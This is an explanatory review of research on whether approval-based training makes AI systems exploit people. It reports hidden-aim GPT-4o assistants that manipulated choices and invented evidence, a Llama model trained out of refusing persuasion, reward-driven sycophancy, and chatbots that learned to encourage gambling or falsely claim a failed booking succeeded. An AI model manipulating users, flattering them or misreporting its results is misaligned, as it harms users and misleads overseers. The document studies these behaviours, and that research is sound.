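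The 233 participants each worked through three imaginary situations. About half chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that probably didn't exist and one whose subscription fees would exceed the budget, while the harmful responses to emotional problems included withdrawing and self-blame. People rated the four options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All three assistants had the person's results from a short personality test.

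The figures are the shares of decisions in which people's top choice changed for the worse or for the better. A switch from one harmful option to another counts as a change for the worse.

| Version of GPT-4o | Products: worse | Products: better | Emotional problems: worse | Emotional problems: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
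| Manipulative, with a list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim raised the rate of harmful changes by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. The list of tactics did not raise it further, probably because GPT-4o could already pressure people without it. Most participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful.

Much of this effect meets the test for exploitation. All four options and their drawbacks were on the screen, so a person who checked them against the stated needs and budget would have earned the assistant no points. Trust in the assistant explains much of the effect. But people could not have known about the hidden aim, and the assistants sometimes made up evidence, so part of the effect came from missing or false information that would mislead careful people too. The choices were also imaginary, and people might take more care with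 their own money.

The experiment shows that a model can exploit people without reward training for that purpose. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on human feedback, so the experiment doesn't show what a model could do with no reward training at all. The human feedback may have helped make GPT-4o fluent, agreeable and good at following instructions, including harmful ones.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, compared stages of training directly. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, altered to seldom refuse requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it to imitate conspiracy websites, which ended the refusals. Next they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, a close relative of RLHF that needs no separate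 reward model. This method shows the model two arguments for the same claim and makes the more persuasive one more likely relative to the other.

The 835 participants each read texts on ten political questions, such as whether the United States should keep the penny. Everyone outside the neutral group got texts adapted to their own profile. The figures are the average change in participants' attitude ratings from before to after reading.

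| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, told to be persuasive | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| The same, then trained to imitate persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then given preference optimisation | 0.185 |

Imitation raised the change by 0.076, a modest effect (d = 0.30). Preference optimisation, the last stage, raised it by less than 0.01, which is well within chance. But the spread of the answers implies a 95% margin from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.06, so the last stage could have added nearly as much as imitation did. Dalmiere and colleagues took the preference pairs from the same collection of arguments that the model had already imitated, so it had little new to learn from them.

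An instruction to persuade had no measurable effect with GPT-4, but a similar instruction had a large effect in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. Participants in that experiment had a long conversation with GPT-4o about a choice that was new to them, whereas those in the GPT-4 study read a single text on each political question. So a prompt can be enough to make a model influence people, but this depends on the model and the situation. In any case, a change of attitude isn't evidence of exploitation, since good arguments change minds too.

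In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models tended to repeat a user's political views back to them even before RLHF, and that RLHF did not remove the tendency. Those models are long out of date, but the finding fits Turner's account, since the models could have picked up this kind of flattery from human writing.

Reward training is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. Instructions or imitation can produce exploitation without it, and it can't strengthen an exploit that the system never tries. It could still be the cause in a particular case, such as when a chatbot flatters its users. To find out how much reward training contributed, researchers have to compare the model before and after that training, using the same users and instructions.

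## The case that results from games say little about other settings

Even a careful comparison of a model before and after reward training shows only what happened in the task the researchers chose. Dezfouli and colleagues write that their method "can in principle be applied to any decision-making task", and their paper opens by mentioning advertisers, confidence tricksters and politicians. A sceptic can accept all their findings and still doubt that these apply to advertising, fraud or politics.

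One reason to doubt that these results apply elsewhere is that people in the experiments could do little to protect themselves. In the button task, the adversary controlled what both buttons paid. People had nothing to check the payouts against and no reason to think they had an opponent. They received 40 cents for taking part and a cent for each payout, so they had little to gain from working out what was going on. Someone choosing a loan can ask a friend, compare lenders or walk away, and a lender who cheats them may lose other customers.

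The adversary also had few options: four in the button task, five in the trust game and two in the attention test. It could try each of them many times during training, but a chatbot can't try every answer it might give. On the other hand, a system that can write anything has many more ways to influence people.

### Exploits that exist only in the model

A more technical objection is that a learner model can predict badly in the unfamiliar situations an adversary creates. Statisticians call the change in the model's inputs covariate shift, and the resulting mistakes are extrapolation errors. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) traces such errors to a mismatch between the recorded data and the situations and actions the new policy produces.

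Suppose a shop finds that 2% of customers buy something when it sends no reminders, 3% when it sends one a week, and 4% when it sends two. A model that fits a straight line to these figures predicts that 22% would buy if they got 20 reminders a week. An adversary rewarded for sales in this model will therefore send as many reminders as it can, although real customers would probably block the shop long before they got 20. People in the simulation seem to give in to pestering only because the model assumes that every extra reminder raises sales by the same amount.

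The problem remains even if the model's estimates are too low as often as they are too high, because the adversary looks for the highest one. Suppose ten sales tactics have no effect on people, and the model's estimate of each effect has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the tactic with the highest estimate will appear to raise sales by 7.7 points. With a hundred such tactics, the average rises to 12.5 points.

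Errors also build up over long interactions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains this for a program that imitates recorded behaviour. Once the program enters an unfamiliar situation, its mistakes may keep it in unfamiliar situations until the end. If the chance of entering one is ε at each of H steps, the expected number of mistakes is roughly εH²/2. With ε at 0.1%, that is 0.05 mistakes in 10 steps but 5 in 100. A model that imitates a person has the same problem, so it should be less reliable over a month of conversation than over a hundred button presses.

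The button adversary's main exploit also worked on people, with about three-quarters of its simulated effect carrying over. But the adversary relied on a model fitted to hundreds of people doing the same task, and few open-ended settings offer data that matches the intended use so closely.

Chatbot developers often use another language model to play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of pushing back as people would. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0 to 100 scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator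 scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators included GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both from 2025. Newer models may do better, although Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic users.

A system trained against such users could learn to rely on patience that real customers don't have. One remedy is to vary the simulated people. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from old London court records. Some faced only simulated judges who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability, while others faced judges with various biases. Training with varied judges improved persuasion by 2.5% to 12%, even when the judge was GPT-5-mini, which played no part in the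 training. This suggests that variety makes a persuader less dependent on one model's quirks, but the test involved no human judges.

### Are people gullible?

In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a psychological argument that supports the sceptic. He argues that if listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would take advantage of them until listening no longer benefited them. He concludes that people must have evolved ways to accept useful messages and reject harmful ones, which he calls open vigilance. People check whether a message fits their beliefs, whether its arguments are good, and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes him as saying that, by default, "we veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas".

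Studies of advice-taking find that people give too little weight to what others tell them. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* explains this as a sensible precaution, since advisers have interests of their own, and adds that trust and good arguments can overcome it. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. Mercier points to the many propaganda and advertising campaigns that failed. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he says that dozens if not hundreds of experiments show people changing their minds in the sensible direction when given good arguments.

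A rival account, truth-default theory, holds that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious. The two views differ less in practice than in theory, because vigilance also depends on cues. In an experiment described in *Beware of vested interests*, people judged whether conclusions followed logically from a small survey. They spotted more of the faulty conclusions when these came from a corrupt politician than from a respected member of the community. A chatbot with a hidden aim gives no such warning, which may be why most people in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues found the manipulative assistants helpful.

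Traditions of Conflict accepts that people aren't especially gullible but denies that this makes deception rare. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a stranger who pretended to be a doctor, and he explains that refusing would have meant calling the man a fraud to his face. The failure of mass propaganda is weak evidence about this kind of encounter, and a chatbot's conversation with one person is more like this encounter than like mass propaganda.

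The review also points out that if people resist messages that conflict with their views, they may too readily believe messages that support those views. Open vigilance would then give little protection against a system that flatters users or agrees with them. It gives none in the button task, where people received payouts but no messages.

### Learning to resist

People can also learn from their losses. Spiliopoulos (2008), in *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games*, had people play 100 rounds against each of three programs built to exploit common habits. People were far less likely to repeat a move after a win and change it after a loss when they played the program that exploited this habit, and they randomised better against programs that looked for longer patterns. In *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*,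 opponents played straightforwardly for three games and then switched to deception. Nearly everyone lost the key round of the fourth game, but more than half won that round in later games.

Some programs gain little by exploiting people. *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents* (Dyson, 2021) tested a rock-paper-scissors program that looked for players' favourite moves. Players won 31–33% of rounds and lost 33–34%, depending on the version of the game. In one version they played rock 34.8% of the time, paper 33.9% and scissors 31.3%. Always playing paper against that mix would earn only 0.348 − 0.313 = 0.035 a round, about a third of what that strategy earned against the invented rock player.

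But the order of people's moves offers more to exploit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, built a program from several simple models, each of which predicted a player's next move from a different number of earlier ones. In each round, the program used whichever model had done best recently. It beat more than 95% of 52 students over 300 rounds, although they knew they were playing an AI and earned money for winning. Its average lead was about 37 wins, or 0.12 a round. Overall, these students preferred rock about as slightly as Dyson's players did, so most of the gain probably came from patterns in their sequences. The program was not trained with reward, but it learned from each opponent during the match, and the students did not learn enough to stop it.

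Reward training itself did less well in an older experiment. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2002) reports on people playing against simple reinforcement learning programs. The programs were better than people at detecting opportunities, but responded to them too weakly to earn more. People played much the same way whichever program they faced, which makes the adaptation that Spiliopoulos found look less dependable.

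Where both sides can gain from cooperating, people can also retaliate. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. An extortionate program sometimes cooperates after the other player has cooperated, but never after they have defected. If a person always defects, both they and the program get 1 point a round. If the person always cooperates, they average 1.9 points and the program averages 3.7.

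In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 people play 60 rounds each against either an extortionate program or a generous one, which let its partner do at least as well as itself. People didn't know they were playing a program. They cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity, so the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Refusing to cooperate cost people money, but it cost the most extortionate program about 2.6 times as much.

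This kind of extortion does not depend on a bias, because it should work best on someone who cares only about money. In this experiment, people's concern for fairness protected them, and a program maximising its own earnings would have chosen the generous strategy over the extortionate one.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play the game, varying its length and what the players knew.

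| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know they were playing a computer | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| People knew | No clear difference | Extortion earned 30% more |

In the long game, people who knew they faced a computer gradually cooperated more with the extortioner. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. Giving in also earned them more money than refusing, so it was not a financial mistake. The result still weakens the sceptic's case, because telling people they faced a machine made them less likely to resist.

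Whether resistance works also depends on the stakes. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) found that when the player who finished ahead got a bonus, human extortioners refused to back down and their partners gave in. Without such a bonus, extortion can be self-defeating. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of an equilibrium, and elsewhere it ended cooperation.

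### Systems that learn from real users

The problem of extrapolation disappears if a system doesn't need a model of people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a system learning live can try an action with an uncertain result and observe what happens, whereas one learning from stored data can't test its predictions. In the shop example, a program that actually sent 20 reminders would soon record that people had blocked it.

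Training the button adversary directly on people would have been impractical for Dezfouli and colleagues. At one step per press, 500,000 training steps would take 5,000 people a full session each. A service with a million daily users could collect that many choices in a day, but learning from live users is still slow when the reward arrives months later.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran a small test of a machine that learned while interacting with people. Twenty people moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as small as possible. The machine, whose moves they couldn't see, also affected the bar but was set to minimise a different quantity. It responded in proportion to each person's movement, tried two slightly different proportions, and adjusted towards the one that made its own quantity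 smaller. After repeated adjustments, people ended up close to the machine's ideal point, which left them with a larger bar.

The machine never modelled what the people wanted, and the people responded almost optimally to what they could see. The machine's advantage came from hidden moves and from choosing a whole policy while people chose single movements, so the result is not evidence that it exploited a bias. With two other learning methods, the result shifted in people's favour.

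A second reply to the sceptic is that small effects matter when a system has many users. If 100 million people each make one choice a week, a shift of one percentage point changes a million choices a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small from an even split, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups. A large service has enough users for this, so it could learn to use effects that most laboratory studies would miss. Mercier accepts a similar point, writing that a minor nudge between nearly identical products can make a huge difference to companies, though it may make none to the buyer. His point about the buyer is fair for toothpaste, but not for loans or medical advice.

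Adaptation depends on feedback that people often lack. In rock-paper-scissors, a player learns the result at once, but *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* cites research in which people still usually needed tens of rounds to gain an advantage over opponents who followed a pattern. Someone who opens a restaurant on a chatbot's advice may wait a year for the result, and will never see what would have happened with better advice. Feedback can also mislead people if the system controls it. In the button task, people had a hundred rounds in which to learn, but they couldn't see the payouts they missed, which was the information they needed.

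### What would count against the sceptic

The sceptic's case would be much weaker if a reward-trained system changed how people spent their own money or time in open-ended interactions, where they could consult others or leave, and if the effect lasted after they learned what the system was rewarded for. The last condition helps to distinguish bias from missing information. If people stop following a chatbot's advice once they know it earns a commission, they probably followed it because they lacked that information, whereas a bias is more likely if they keep following advice they would reject from anyone else. An effect that disappears on disclosure can still do harm when users aren't told what the system is rewarded for.

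The existing experiments each meet only some of these conditions. The students who lost at rock-paper-scissors knew their opponent was trying to beat them, but they had only three possible moves. People talked freely with the assistants that Sabour and colleagues tested, but their choices were hypothetical and they didn't know the assistants' aim. A better test would randomly assign people to use either a reward-trained system or its base policy for a real decision, tell half of each group what the reward was, and check their choices again some weeks later. The sceptic would predict that the two systems would lead to much the same choices among people who knew the reward.

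## When training on approval amplifies a bias: the mathematics

Part of the comparison between an RLHF-trained system and its base policy can be calculated mathematically. This helps with a question on which the first three views disagree, namely whether optimising human approval by itself makes a chatbot exploit people's biases. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study a simple case where a user expresses a false belief and the chatbot either agrees or corrects them. They work out which policy scores best and when it agrees more often than the base policy.

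### The policy with the best score

The KL penalty in RLHF is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) over the answers y that the new policy π gives to a prompt x. The divergence is zero only when π matches the base policy. Let k = 1/β be the strength of optimisation (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for this strength). A policy's score, its average reward minus the penalty, is then

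E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/k) KL(π, π_base)

The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its reward:

π_k(y | x) = π_base(y | x) e^(k r(x, y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(kr) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy scores higher, take logarithms, which gives k r = log(π_k / π_base) + log Z. Substituting this for r turns the score into

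(1/k) log Z − (1/k) KL(π, π_k)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second costs nothing only when π equals π_k.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, agreeing earns 1, correcting earns 0, and k is 1. Agreeing answers then get a weight of e, or about 2.72, and corrections get a weight of 1. The share of answers that agree becomes

0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.54

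The KL penalty stops it from going further.

| Share of answers that agree | Average reward | KL penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (base policy) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 54% (best policy) | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

If correcting earns 1 and agreeing earns 0, the same calculation lowers agreement to about 14%. If the base policy never agrees, agreement stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any weight is zero.

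### The condition for growth

The same reasoning works for any behaviour. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Its average under the best policy is E[g e^(kr)] / Z, where E is the average over the base policy's answers. Subtracting the base average, E[g], and remembering that Z = E[e^(kr)], gives

change = (E[g e^(kr)] − E[g] E[e^(kr)]) / Z = Cov(g, e^(kr)) / Z

Z is always positive, so the behaviour grows exactly when it covaries, under the base policy, with the exponential weight. Put more simply, it grows when the answers that show it have a higher average weight than the answers that don't. If p is the base share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the change is

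p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy nearly always does the same thing. With the rewards in the example, a base policy that agrees 1% of the time would agree only 2.7% of the time after training.

When optimisation is weak, e^(kr) is close to 1 + kr, and the change is roughly

k p (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

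For k = 0.1, this predicts a rise of 2.1 percentage points in the example, which matches the exact answer to one decimal place. Under weak optimisation, then, we only need to know which kind of answer earns more reward on average.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

In RLHF, a gap in reward between agreeing and correcting comes from the ratings. The usual assumption is that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability P = σ(r(A) − r(B)). The difference in reward is then the log-odds of the preference, log(P / (1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over pairs that compare an agreeing answer with a correction, since only those pairs can separate the two groups. If the assumption about raters holds and there is unlimited data, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

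The gap of 1 in the example corresponds to raters who prefer agreement 73% of the time. If they preferred it only 55% of the time, the gap would be 0.2, and agreement would rise from 30% to 34% with k = 1. With k = 5 it would rise to 54%, the same level the stronger bias produced with k = 1. Optimising harder can therefore produce a lot of sycophancy from a slight bias.

The share of comparisons that agreement wins doesn't determine whether training makes it more common. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% lose 99% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because a near-certain loss has very large negative log-odds. Very weak optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly rarer. With k = 1, though, agreement rises to 37%, because the best policy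 drops the agreeing answers that nearly always lose and gives more of the other agreeing answers.

Real preferences may not fit the assumed formula, but Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough bias still produces a gap. For example, if every preference lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 (about a 56% preference) is enough to produce one.

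Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, in the second case, the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Many raters may also share the bias because they work under the same conditions. If so, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, checking whether raters agree with each other would not remove it.

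An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets more closely, using a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The first three columns of the table compare the preferred answer with the rejected one. The last column covers invalid claims about moral or personal matters, and shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable.

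| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference on invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, because users are often right. The last column matters more for sycophancy, and there the direction of the preference differs between datasets. If these differences carried over to rewards, optimisation would make a chatbot more sycophantic on such claims with Chatbot Arena's ratings and slightly less sycophantic with Community Alignment's. Chatbot Arena's high figure fits the conjecture about people rating their own prompts, since its users judge answers to their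 own questions, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these ratings.

They also raise a possibility that the theorem excludes. The theorem assumes that the reward model can score every prompt separately, so approval for agreeing with true claims doesn't affect the scores for agreeing with false ones. A real reward model generalises, and might learn from many true claims to reward agreement in general, so the reward could be biased even if the raters were unbiased.

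### Rare answers and strong optimisation

As k grows, the exponential weight depends more and more on the highest rewards, so a few answers with very high ratings can outweigh a difference in the averages and reverse the direction of the change. The table shows the share of agreeing answers under the best policy, again starting from 30%.

| Rewards | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing earns 1, correcting earns 0 | 41% | 54% | 76% |
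| The same, but one correction in 100 earns 5 | 39% | 32% | 1% |
| Correcting earns 1, agreeing earns 0, but one agreeing answer in 100 earns 5 | 22% | 28% | 93% |

The second row follows an example from Shapira and colleagues, in which strong optimisation favours a few brilliant corrections. In the more worrying third row, corrections earn far more reward on average, so a developer who tried weak optimisation would see sycophancy fall. But stronger optimisation would favour the rare kind of agreement that raters love, or that the reward model wrongly predicts they will love.

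*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result about an extreme version of this problem. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with size, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the base policy and being no more useful. A KL penalty therefore gives little protection against such errors. The two open reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring, but both were small models from that period.

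### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the base policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than y. Answer y wins only if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, so selection multiplies its base probability by N U(y)^(N−1). The change in a behaviour is then

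N Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Picking the highest-scoring of N answers gives the earlier result with a different weight. If every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction, the user sees a correction only when all N answers are corrections. In the example, each answer has a 70% chance of being a correction, so this happens with probability 0.7^N. The chance that the user sees an agreeing answer rises from 30% with one answer to 51% with two, 76% with four and 94% with eight.

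The size of the gap makes no difference to best-of-eight selection, which uses only the order of the scores. If agreeing scored 0.01 higher than correcting, and nothing else affected the score, best-of-eight would still agree 94% of the time, whereas RLHF with k = 1 would raise agreement by only 0.2 percentage points. In practice, other differences in quality would often outweigh such a small gap.

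*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a variant of best-of-N that samples a random number of answers comes very close to the RLHF solution. It also shows that the true quality of the chosen answer can rise and then fall as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that quality falls because large samples contain unusual answers that the reward model judges poorly.

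### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour sycophancy. They took questions from collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added either a wrong suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the chatbot's earlier answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

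Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts, and the share was similar for all three reward models. On most prompts, the factual answers had the higher average reward. The instructions used to produce the two sets of answers may also have changed their tone, so some of the difference in reward could come from the models scoring encouraging language higher.

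Next, they applied best-of-N selection to a version of Llama 3 that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Larger values of N made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This was expected, because they used the same kind of reward model to measure the gap and to pick the answers. But they had measured the gap on a different language model's answers, so the test shows that a gap found with one model can predict what happens with another.

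The version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version trained without it. This result comes from only one pair of models, but it is compatible with a reward that favours facts on most prompts. If the reward for agreement were 1 higher than for correction on 35% of prompts and 0.2 lower on the rest, training with k = 1 would raise overall agreement from 30% to about 36%.

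These reward models are fairly old. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four newer ones and an older one on questions that each model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The newer models did better than the older one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how a model's tendency to agree with users grew during training when an AI judge replaced human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model to score well on it and another to score well on its opposite. The copies trained on the values wrongly gave in to users more often than those trained on the opposites. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps,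 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. They chose the values to produce an effect, so these figures don't measure how large it would be in a normal product.

AI judges can have biases of their own, even if feedback from rules or models could avoid inheriting raters' biases, as Shapira and colleagues suggest. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

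### The smallest correction

If developers can't remove the bias from the ratings, they can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by e^(−kλ). Agreement stays at its base level when the two groups have equal average weights, that is, when e^(−kλ) m₁ = m₀. The penalty is therefore

λ = (1/k) log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the first example λ is 1, and agreement goes back from 54% to 30%. In the last row of the table above, no penalty is needed with k at 0.5 or 1, but with k = 2 it has to be 1.7. A penalty that works under weak optimisation may be too small once a developer optimises harder.

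Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to the ordinary RLHF solution, measured by KL divergence, that keeps the model from agreeing with the false belief more often than the base policy does. The model keeps whatever else the reward taught it about writing a good correction or a good agreeing answer. It also still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, as the base policy did. Since a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, they also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps agreement from increasing only on average.

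They did not train a model with the penalty. To use it, a developer needs a program that detects when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it, and a model may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the program misses. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the signal for agreement from inside their reward models, but they could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

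Penalties can also have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised a small Llama model for long answers. It wrote shorter ones but expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Nobody has shown that a penalty on agreement would have similar side effects, but a developer using one would need to check more than the rate of agreement.

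### What each view can claim

The theorem gives considerable support to the view that the objective is enough to explain exploitation. If the learned reward favours agreement and the base policy sometimes agrees, the best policy agrees more than the base policy does, whatever the chatbot understands or wants. This meets the test for exploitation if the raters prefer agreement because of a bias, since raters without that bias would reward the correction. If they prefer it only because they don't know the facts, the chatbot is benefiting from their lack of information.

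But optimising approval doesn't lead to sycophancy by itself. In the example, the same objective raised agreement to 54% or cut it to 14%, depending on what raters approved of. This supports the view that the training set-up matters, since developers choose the raters, the base policy and the strength of optimisation. The condition also applies to each prompt separately, so if the prompt reveals who is asking, agreement can grow with one kind of user and shrink with another. Experiments with mixed users can test this.

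Turner's view that training builds habits fits the formula well, because the formula describes training as only making existing answers more or less common. Best-of-N selection is an even clearer case because it doesn't change the language model. The model can't have learned to pursue reward through selection, yet the system as a whole can exploit raters' biases.

However, the formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which actual training may not reach. Suppose a new way of flattering people appears in one base answer in a million and earns a reward 1 higher than everything else. According to the formula, it makes up half of all answers once k reaches about 14. In practice, the model may never produce it during policy-gradient training. But over a long training run, a model can also build new strategies out of partial successes, and we can't use the theorem to predict which ones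 it will find or when. Habits can also spread for reasons that have little to do with the reward gap. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up sycophancy from neutral preference data, depending on which model wrote the answers.

The theorem requires neither a game nor a limit on the number of possible answers, which is an advantage for people who doubt that results from games apply elsewhere. But it is about what raters reward, and it can't predict whether users will believe a sycophantic answer or be harmed by it.

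The formula also leaves out how a chatbot's answers influence the rest of a conversation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent of each other. Shapira and colleagues allow a prompt to include earlier messages, but the chatbot's answer has no effect on which prompt comes next. In their formula, a chatbot that flattered a user today to win more trust tomorrow would gain nothing from that trust.

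## Language models trained on approval: what the experiments found

A chatbot trained on approval could learn to flatter some users and be frank with others if their messages reveal something about them. Williams and colleagues tested for this by training small language models on ratings from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations before they trained it on the ratings.

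Training went in rounds:

1. Another language model played the users, each of whom discussed a problem or request with the chatbot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 opening situations, so none came up twice in a run.
2. The model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, from that user's point of view.
3. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
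4. A preference method called KTO made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. The updated chatbot then began the next round.

Williams and colleagues used KTO as a stand-in for the stronger reinforcement learning methods they expect developers to use. They got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, with an algorithm that only imitates the best-rated conversations.

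There were four settings, and at first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour.

| Setting | What the users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot therapist | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling, drug use or violence | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always failed | Replies that didn't mention the error | To claim the booking had worked, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
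| Asking whether to try something risky for the first time | Conversations in which they tried it, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Asking political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds, and so did three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets, and the therapy chatbot, after training, called the plan clever.

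The therapy setting meets the test for exploitation most clearly. A user who wanted to quit gambling and rated the advice by whether it helped would have given encouragement to gamble a low score. The false booking confirmations are different because the user couldn't see that the tool had failed. Even a user with no bias would have been pleased until they arrived at the theatre and found they had no booking.

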